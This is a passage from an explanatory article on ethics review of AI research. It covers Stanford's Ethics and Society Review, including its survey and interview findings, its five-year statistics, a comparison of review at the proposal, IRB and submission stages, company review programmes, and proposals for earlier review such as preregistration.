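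In the third case, a team wanted to detect stress among people at work, which an oppressive employer could exploit. In its first statement, the team promised to take privacy seriously but gave no details. The panel asked for specific design features, and the researchers described how they would protect the data, but not what would happen once someone sold the technology. The review ended when they agreed to explain the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. Those explanations could influence other engineers, but a review at the very start of a project still ended in a promise of more text, as many ethics reviews at conferences do.

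### What researchers said it changed

After the first year, Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants and received replies from 23 projects. Of those who replied, 58% said the ESR had influenced their project's design. The figure was 67% among those who had been through further discussion. All respondents were willing to go through the process again, although 37% of those whom the panel had passed without further discussion would do so only if required.

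In interviews with 16 researchers, the results were more modest:

- Four named something specific they had changed, and two of these described the change as significant. One team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy.
- Six were at too early a stage to name a change but expected the process to shape their work.
- Five said it had changed nothing in the design.
- One said it might have, but the panel's concerns were about data that the researcher had already collected.

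A quarter of the interviewees could therefore point to a concrete change, while 58% of survey respondents reported an influence. Both figures can be right, because a person can feel influenced without changing anything specific, but the lower one is the better guide to what researchers did. Twelve of the 35 projects did not answer the survey. If the ESR had influenced none of those, the share would fall from 58% to about 38%.

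The study also had no control group. Bernstein and colleagues had no record of what the researchers thought or planned before the ESR, and a few had applied for the grant partly because of it. The interviews took place soon after the review, too early to show whether the teams kept their promises. The ESR planned to check each project again through its annual grant report, which could show whether they did.

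On 26 of the 35 seed projects, the panel raised an issue that the applicants had not mentioned. Applicants wrote most often about who was represented in their data, while the panel more often raised harms to particular groups. The panel also questioned the use of public data in two projects, which no applicant had done. Stanford's applicants left gaps in their statements, as the nanoscience researchers in the British pilot had, but at Stanford someone with other expertise read the statements and replied.

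Reviewers can also drop a bad question during a conversation, which isn't possible with a form. The panel asked one team how it would share its findings on sea level with nearby indigenous communities. The researchers explained that living close to an ice sheet does not by itself mean a community will see more sea level rise, and the panel dropped the question. One of the researchers said that having to invent an answer for a form would have felt like "servicing a bureaucratic process".

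There is some evidence that review makes researchers anticipate problems, as defenders of IRBs claim. An engineer recalled that the team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it did not want the panel to find an obvious one first. Authors who expect hardly anyone to read their impact statement lack this incentive. But other interviewees wanted more help, including a medical researcher who said the ESR had not helped with the hardest part, deciding whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

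Stanford could learn much more from a randomized trial. Every applicant would write the statement, and the panel would comment immediately on a random half of the lower-risk proposals and a year later on the rest. Comparing the two groups' plans and the data collected during that year would show what the panel's comments add, but not what writing the statement does, since every team would have written one.

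### The scheme after five years

By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, covering $67 million in funding, according to a letter its organisers sent to the US National Science Foundation (Stanford HAI, 2024). That averages roughly $400,000 a proposal, a large enough sum that most academics would answer a panel's questions to get it. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and the worsening of inequality in 60%. The organisers had also replaced the first year's brief instructions with a template that prompts applicants to consider, for instance, whose interests the project leaves out and what happens if the system fails.

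The letter describes one case in which the review seems to have had effects beyond the project. A team was developing software to predict how toxic new chemicals would be. Examples in the ESR's instructions led the researchers to realise that someone could use the software to find poisons. They proposed publicising its intended uses and monitoring how people used it, and the panel encouraged them to go further. The researchers then consulted government officials, companies and other scientists, and decided that the existing guidance was inadequate. They returned voluntarily to the ESR, which began to develop its own framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

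The organisers wrote the letter to persuade the NSF to adopt something similar. It doesn't include the number of projects that changed or how often the panel recommended against funding, although it describes what happens when the panel does so. A count of commitments made and kept across 160 proposals would be more useful than the first year's survey.

### What a team can still change

| When | Who asks | What the team can still change | What the team does not know yet |
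|---|---|---|---|
| Grant proposal | ESR panel | The research question, collaborators, data and safeguards, or whether to go ahead | How well the method will work and for whom |
| Before recruiting participants | IRB | Procedures, recruitment, consent and parts of the design | How participants will respond |
| Paper submission | Conference checklist and reviewers | The text, some extra analysis, and the release of code or models if they are not yet public | How others will use the published work |

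Early review gives a team more options but less information. The tutoring team could promise to test its system on different students, but it had not yet built the system, so it could not report whether it worked badly for some of them. Six of the 16 people interviewed about the ESR could not yet say what would change. AI projects also move quickly enough that a plan approved in January may no longer describe the project by summer. One professor told Do and colleagues that a team can finish a paper in three months. IRBs require researchers to seek approval for design changes, while the ESR relies on its annual check.

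A checklist at submission can therefore catch things that no panel could have known about a year earlier. It is also the only one of the three that reaches research without a grant or human participants. But it can come too late to change the work. The panel's concerns might have changed the project of the researcher who had already collected the data if they had arrived before data collection, the only stage they applied to.

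### Review inside companies and proposals for earlier review

Companies can also review research early, and they control staff and computers as well as money. Microsoft Research set up an ethics review programme in 2013, seven years before NeurIPS first tried ethics review, so the conference can't have inspired it. The programme considers effects on communities and societies as well as on individual participants, so much more of the company's research needs review than under the usual IRB rules. Bernstein and colleagues drew on the programme for this reason, but they do not report how many projects it changed. They suggest that other companies tie review to the allocation of interns or permanent posts, which industrial researchers need as much as academics need grants.

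A company's reviewers could stop a project that no university board or conference would ever see, but their employer may want the product. Bernstein and colleagues cite research suggesting that corporate compliance departments do not necessarily make an organisation behave more ethically and can exist for show. Outsiders could better judge these internal reviews if companies published how many projects they had reviewed, altered and stopped, even without naming them.

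For publicly funded work, Stanford HAI suggested in its letter that the NSF, which already requires applicants to describe how their research could benefit society, also ask them about possible harm in the same place. Reviewers would consider the harm alongside the scientific merit, with help from an extra specialist where needed. This would be cheaper than a separate board and would reach far more researchers. However, applicants would be disclosing risks to the people deciding whether to fund them, whereas the ESR reviews a proposal only after the institute has decided it wants to fund it. The NSF could avoid this problem by asking only successful applicants for a full statement.

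Hantke and colleagues point to two 2024 proposals from computer security researchers. Hantke and other researchers suggested preregistration, much like the registration of clinical trials, and Dirksen and colleagues proposed "Federated Review Boards" to carry out ethical review at an early stage. Such boards could supply the technical knowledge that many IRBs lack. They would probably have to be compulsory to reach the teams that need them most, since a voluntary advice service in the field closed partly because few people used it.

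Preregistration would be awkward for some AI and security work because a public plan could give an idea away to competitors or warn a system's owner that someone is about to test it. The registry would have to keep plans sealed until publication. But preregistration would provide a dated record of what a team meant to do before anyone asked about harm, which nearly all the research on impact statements, IRBs and the ESR lacks. If the team registered its plan before the review and again afterwards, anyone could compare the two versions and see what the review had changed.
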